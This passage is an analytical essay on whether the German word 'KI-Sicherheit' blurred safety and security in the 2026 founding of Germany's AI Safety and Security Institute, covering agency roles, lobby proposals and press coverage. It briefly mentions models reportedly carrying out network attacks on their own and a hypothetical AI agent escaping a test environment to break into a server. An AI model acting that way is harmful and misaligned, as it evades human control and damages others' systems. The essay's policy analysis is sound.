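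Misuse has its own row in the table because English writers disagree about whether it belongs to safety or security, and a translator can avoid taking sides by naming it directly. The table does not apply to official names. A translator does best to give these in the original language and explain them at first mention, since a reader may want to look them up.

Fox and Leicht write: "Ein KI-Sicherheits-Institut wäre für die Bundesregierung die primäre Anlaufstelle". They want to protect the country from threats to national security, such as geopolitical rivals who could use AI as a military weapon, and their headline uses "AI Security Institute". The sentence therefore translates as "An AI security institute would be the federal government's first point of contact". The same compound needs a different translation when the speaker has other risks in mind. DFKI's chief executive, Antonio Krüger,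 wanted a national institute to watch the development of AI and its risks in general, and the English version of his statement has "AI Safety Institute".

In the other direction, a word-for-word translation of Hogarth's sentence about the British institute, "The Institute's focus from the start has been on security", would tell Germans that a *Sicherheitsinstitut* had always focused on *Sicherheit*. Hogarth meant protecting the public from serious risks, and the government's examples were mostly of people using AI to do harm. "Das Institut hat sich von Anfang an auf die nationale Sicherheit konzentriert" (the institute has concentrated on national security from the start) makes his point clear. *Cybersicherheit* would be too narrow, because the institute also studies chemical and biological weapons.

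## The German institute of 2026: what the ambiguity did and did not cause

On 8 June 2026 Germany's National Security Council, which the chancellor chairs, decided to set up a national institute to examine advanced AI models. The institute began work in Berlin on 31 August. Its full name is the AI Safety and Security Institute (DE-AISI), but German newspapers mostly call it the *KI-Sicherheitsinstitut*.

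Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, trace the council's decision to a statement that Germany endorsed in Seoul in May 2024. The governments there wanted safety institutes to work on "AI safety research, testing, and/or developing guidance". As Pralle and colleagues read it, the council's decision two years later seems to be mainly about what advanced models mean for Germany's cybersecurity, so what it approved sounded more like a security institute.

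The debate before the decision suggests a simpler reason for giving the cybersecurity agency the job than a translation accident. The decision looks like such an accident because an official could write *KI-Sicherheit* for "AI safety" and a minister could read it as "AI security".

### From the decision to the opening

That debate was about hacking. Wählisch writes in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (2026) that the issue gained wider attention when Germans discussed whether attackers could use Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, against the country's financial system. According to a letter of 7 May in the Bundestag's lobby register, *Europäische KI-Cybersouveränität* (2026), tests by the British institute showed models including Mythos carrying out complex attacks on company networks on their own for the first time. A council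 responsible for national security had good reason to ask about cybersecurity that June, however it understood *KI-Sicherheit*.

dpa's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* reports that the day after the decision, the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said the institute should follow the British example, test new models such as Mythos quickly and advise the government. Much else remained open, and in July the government told parliament it could not yet give details of the institute's permanent legal structure.

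dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026) reports that the institute opened without a photo call. It was still "virtual", meaning it drew on staff and equipment at two existing agencies, the BSI and the Bundesnetzagentur. According to Pralle and colleagues, a spokesperson for the digital ministry had reportedly confirmed in early August that this virtual core was already working.

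The ministry emphasized safety more at the launch than the council had in June. According to Fame Systems' *Germany Launches AI Safety Institute AISI to Assess AI Risks* (2026), the ministry referred to recent publications on AI safety incidents and to increasingly concrete risks from loss of control. The institute's motto, as quoted in heise online's *KI-Sicherheitsinstitut kommt nach Berlin* (2026), is "KI muss kontrollierbar bleiben" (AI must remain controllable).

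Wildberger returned to the subject four weeks later. According to the news report *Wildberger fordert mehr Sicherheit von KI-Unternehmen* (29 September 2026), he demanded more *Sicherheit* from AI companies because of a growing number of incidents with AI that acts autonomously. Given that reason, most readers probably understood *Sicherheit* as safety rather than security.

### One word, two agencies

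In the first phase, the BSI covers "security" and the Bundesnetzagentur covers "safety". The government needed the English words, or something equally specific, to explain this division.

Invest in Berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026) describes a slightly different division, in which the BSI handles cybersecurity and the Bundesnetzagentur, which also oversees electricity grids and telephone lines, handles safety more broadly. The difference matters for misuse, such as when the institute wants to test whether a model would help someone design a dangerous pathogen. That test belongs to the BSI if "security" includes any deliberate harm, but falls to the Bundesnetzagentur if the BSI handles only cybersecurity.

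An AI agent that escapes from a test environment and breaks into a company's server would concern both agencies. The BSI would want to know how the agent got in, and the Bundesnetzagentur why it tried. Staff can handle such cases together, which is presumably one reason for the joint core. But the distinction between "safety" and "security" is not enough to decide which agency should take a case, for the same reason that sorting cases by intent and by direction sometimes leads to different results.

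The press also explained the two halves of the subject. dpa's English report on the June decision explains both "AI security" and "AI safety". A photo caption in Rhein-Zeitung's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026) does so without the English terms, describing the institute's subject as how reliably an AI system works and how best to protect it from attack and misuse. That one sentence covers most of what the two English terms would have told readers, though they might not guess that "reliably" includes staying under human control.

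### Names and scopes

The groups that lobbied for the institute used different names for it. KIRA, the think tank of Fox and Leicht, has titled its lobby-register entry "AI Security Institute" since March 2025. KIRA wants an independent scientific body, without regulatory powers, that studies AI-enabled threats to national security.

Bitkom also prefers "Security". In a press release of 9 June, Bitkom (2026) uses *KI-Sicherheitsinstitut* in the title and "AI Security Institute" in the text, evidently as synonyms. Its position paper, *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026), has the most detailed list of tasks, which covers offensive cyber capabilities, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and mass manipulation. Bitkom wants no overlap with the BSI or the Bundesnetzagentur. Pralle and colleagues report that industry associations would also leave out labour law, consumer protection,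 data protection and AI ethics, because they think other bodies already handle these competently.

In *Schaffung eines AI Safety Institut* (2026), the KI Bundesverband, an association of German AI companies, asks for a "Safety" institute, but its concern is what almost any English speaker would call security. It argues that Germany has to prepare for cyberattacks carried out with AI, and demands that Germany and Europe build their own AI systems to detect, analyse and repel such attacks.

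Seven researchers from DFKI, the German information-security centre CISPA, and the universities of Oxford and Freiburg also chose "Safety" for their proposed "German AI Safety Institute". *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?*, an article from CERTAIN, a research centre for trusted AI, presents their concept. Two of the seven work at CISPA, so information-security specialists helped to design a safety institute. The group also includes Kersting, the Darmstadt professor who made the crash-test comparison, and Kevin Baum, who warned against simply adding another centre to a fragmented field. Pralle and colleagues are probably referring to this concept when they mention a broader design that researchers proposed in October 2025.

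| Who | Preferred name | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| KIRA | AI Security Institute | AI-enabled threats to national security |
| Bitkom | AI Security Institute | Cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, mass manipulation |
| KI Bundesverband | AI Safety Institut | Preparation for AI-enabled cyberattacks |
| DFKI, CISPA and other researchers | German AI Safety Institute | Broader than the industry proposals |
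| National Security Council, June | None settled in public | Mainly cybersecurity |
| Federal government, August | AI Safety and Security Institute | Security and safety, with more topics to follow |

The name is a poor guide to the scope. Bitkom's "Security" institute would study loss of control, a standard topic of AI safety, while the KI Bundesverband's "Safety" institute would study attacks. All of these groups could choose between two English words instead of relying on *Sicherheit*. If the German noun had blurred the debate, switching to English should have made it clearer, but it did not.

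The main disagreement over scope is also separate from the distinction between safety and security. Bitkom and the researchers can agree that the institute should examine dangerous models, but they differ over how much else it should do. Topics such as discrimination or consumer protection would come under safety, if either word covered them. The British government had the same argument in English when it removed bias from its institute's remit.

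### Did the word mislead anyone?

The argument against *KI-Sicherheit* is that the word has several meanings, readers settle on one, and officials then make worse decisions because they have overlooked the others.

The word is ambiguous, and some of the coverage left it that way. dpa-AFX called the new body an "Institut für die Sicherheit von Künstlicher Intelligenz", which is as ambiguous as *KI-Sicherheit*. Other journalists offered several clues at once. heise online, for example, combined *KI-Sicherheitsinstitut*, "AI Safety", the motto about control and the tag "#Security" in a single Mastodon post. This might confuse readers, but they would hardly conclude that the institute had only one job.

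It is harder to show that readers settled on one meaning. The newspaper Märkische Oderzeitung (MOZ) ran *Neues KI-Sicherheitsinstitut* (2026) with "Cybersicherheit und Expertise" above the headline, and anyone who read no further probably thought of hackers. But in June those words were a fair summary of the council's decision, so a reader who took *Sicherheit* to mean cybersecurity had understood the government correctly.

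The best evidence for a misreading is the claim that the BSI had been doing the institute's work all along. *Germany establishes centre of excellence for AI security*, in the trade publication Euro Security, lists the analysis of modern models, early identification of risks and international cooperation, then states that "such tasks have primarily been carried out by the BSI". A Mastodon user made a similar point under the motto "Neue Einrichtung, alte Strukturen" (new body, old structures). *Germany establishes independent AI Security Institute*, a summary of that post on the news aggregator PulseAugur, describes the BSI as "already handling many of these responsibilities".

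This claim is true if *Sicherheit* means information security, the BSI's usual subject, but doubtful if it means protection against loss of control or biological weapons. A weaker reading is that the BSI had done most of what little the German state did. That could be true even if nobody in Germany had been testing frontier models the way the British did.

dpa was more careful. Its English report credits the BSI with leading the government's work on AI security so far, which is a narrower claim and easier to defend. A writer who reads *KI-Sicherheit* as one subject can get from there to "these tasks" without noticing the change. This may have happened here, and it would be the kind of slip that critics of the word have in mind. But Euro Security makes the broad claim in English, just after a sentence about "AI security". The writer could have made the same mistake by forgetting what the institute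 was for.

The council decided to found a separate body, and by the end of August the plan gave safety to a second agency. The slip would have mattered if it had led the government to think that it needed no institute, or only a bigger BSI.

### The same mixture in English

English-language reporters were no more consistent. The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute* has "Safety" in the headline and "Security" in the first sentence, and describes the goal as assessing effects on cybersecurity. CADE's *Germany plans AI safety institute to assess risks of advanced models* also describes a safety institute with an initial focus on cybersecurity. Wählisch uses both terms. Euro Security still referred to the "British AI Safety Institute", a name the British had dropped more than a year earlier.

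These examples are weaker evidence than they seem. All of these writers were reporting on a German decision, and those who worked from German material had to choose an English word for *Sicherheitsinstitut*, so some of the mixture could come from the German noun. The British renaming is another source, because it left two correct-sounding names for the institute that others wanted to copy. The examples do show that having two words does not make people use them carefully. The Decoder's readers saw both words and still had to work out the scope from the description.

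People who certainly knew the difference between safety and security still mixed the two. AI & Data Summit's *Building a German AI Security Institute* (2026) announced a panel in Berlin on 23 September, at which the vice-president of the Bundesnetzagentur, a head of department at the BSI and a deputy director from the British institute were due to speak. The title mentions only "Security", although one of the two German speakers came from the agency in charge of safety.

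### Ministries, money and access

Much of the dispute would have arisen even if German had separate words for safety and security. Both the digital ministry and the interior ministry are responsible for the institute. The BSI has a legal mandate for information security, and the Bundesnetzagentur had just become the central authority for the EU AI Act in Germany. An institute that combines these two agencies will have a security half and a safety half.

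The arrangement has a drawback unrelated to translation, which is that both German agencies have enforcement powers. Developers let the British institute test models before release because they trust it with confidential information. Pralle and colleagues describe a company that voluntarily shares information with the DE-AISI, and the Bundesnetzagentur then uses it to ask the European Commission to act under the AI Act. A company that foresees this may share nothing. Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute pass on only general findings that could not be traced to a particular developer. The BSI has already described the institute as non-regulatory.

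An unclear scope gives developers another reason to hold back information, because they do not know whether the institute will later move into consumer protection or something close to regulation. Replacing *Sicherheit* with a clearer noun would not help much, because it would not tell developers what the institute may do with the information.

The other open questions have even less to do with the ambiguity of "KI-Sicherheit". Pralle and colleagues ask whether the institute should look only at general-purpose models or also at specialised ones, such as models trained on genomes that could help design pathogens. They recommend a limited company owned by the federal government, partly because ordinary public-sector salaries may not attract the experts. Bitkom wants at least 100 million euros for the first two years and 75 million a year after that. Saarland and Bavaria both wanted to host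 the institute. After Berlin won the first phase, Saarland's economics minister said the state would try again in the second.

### Whether the broad word helped

A vague word can also be useful. People who disagree about what an institute should do can all support a *KI-Sicherheitsinstitut*, because each can take the word to mean their own priority. In *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts* (2026), OpenAI expressed its support on 5 August in a single sentence that offered its experience from abroad and mentioned no tasks. A list of tasks would very likely have drawn more opposition.

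The abbreviation AISI helps in the same way, since it fits every available English name. The government could announce an institute in June and say more about its scope in August. Parliamentary State Secretary Jarzombek has since spoken of a body with more topics and more capacity, which the digital ministry has promised for a second phase. The ministry also wants the institute to examine the opportunities of AI, which neither "safety" nor "security" suggests.

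This explanation is plausible, but no participant is on record as having agreed because of the word. The groups had other reasons to agree. Mythos had frightened them, Germany had made its commitment in Seoul, and Britain already had an institute they could copy. Most of them also wanted a scientific body without powers to punish anyone, which is easier for industry to accept. The breadth of *Sicherheit* may have let them postpone an argument in June.

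### The missing evidence

No published study appears to have tested how Germans understand *KI-Sicherheitsinstitut*. Researchers could easily do so by showing one group of readers a headline with the German compound and another group the same headline with "AI Safety" or "AI Security", and asking both to choose the institute's tasks from a list. If the first group mostly picked tasks involving firewalls and stolen passwords, critics of the word would have a much better case.

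There is also no known case of an official making a wrong decision because they misread the word. This is only weak evidence that it never happened, because people seldom notice such mistakes and have little reason to publish the ones they do notice.

The clearest error in the coverage seems to have had another cause. Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) says in its summary that the institute would assess the risks of AI and also review laws for crises. But according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Nationaler Sicherheitsrat will KI-Sicherheitsinstitut gründen*, the council had decided about such laws, which cover emergency supplies and preparedness, at the same meeting. Die Zeit apparently merged two agenda items and attributed to the institute a task that neither safety nor security researchers had asked for.
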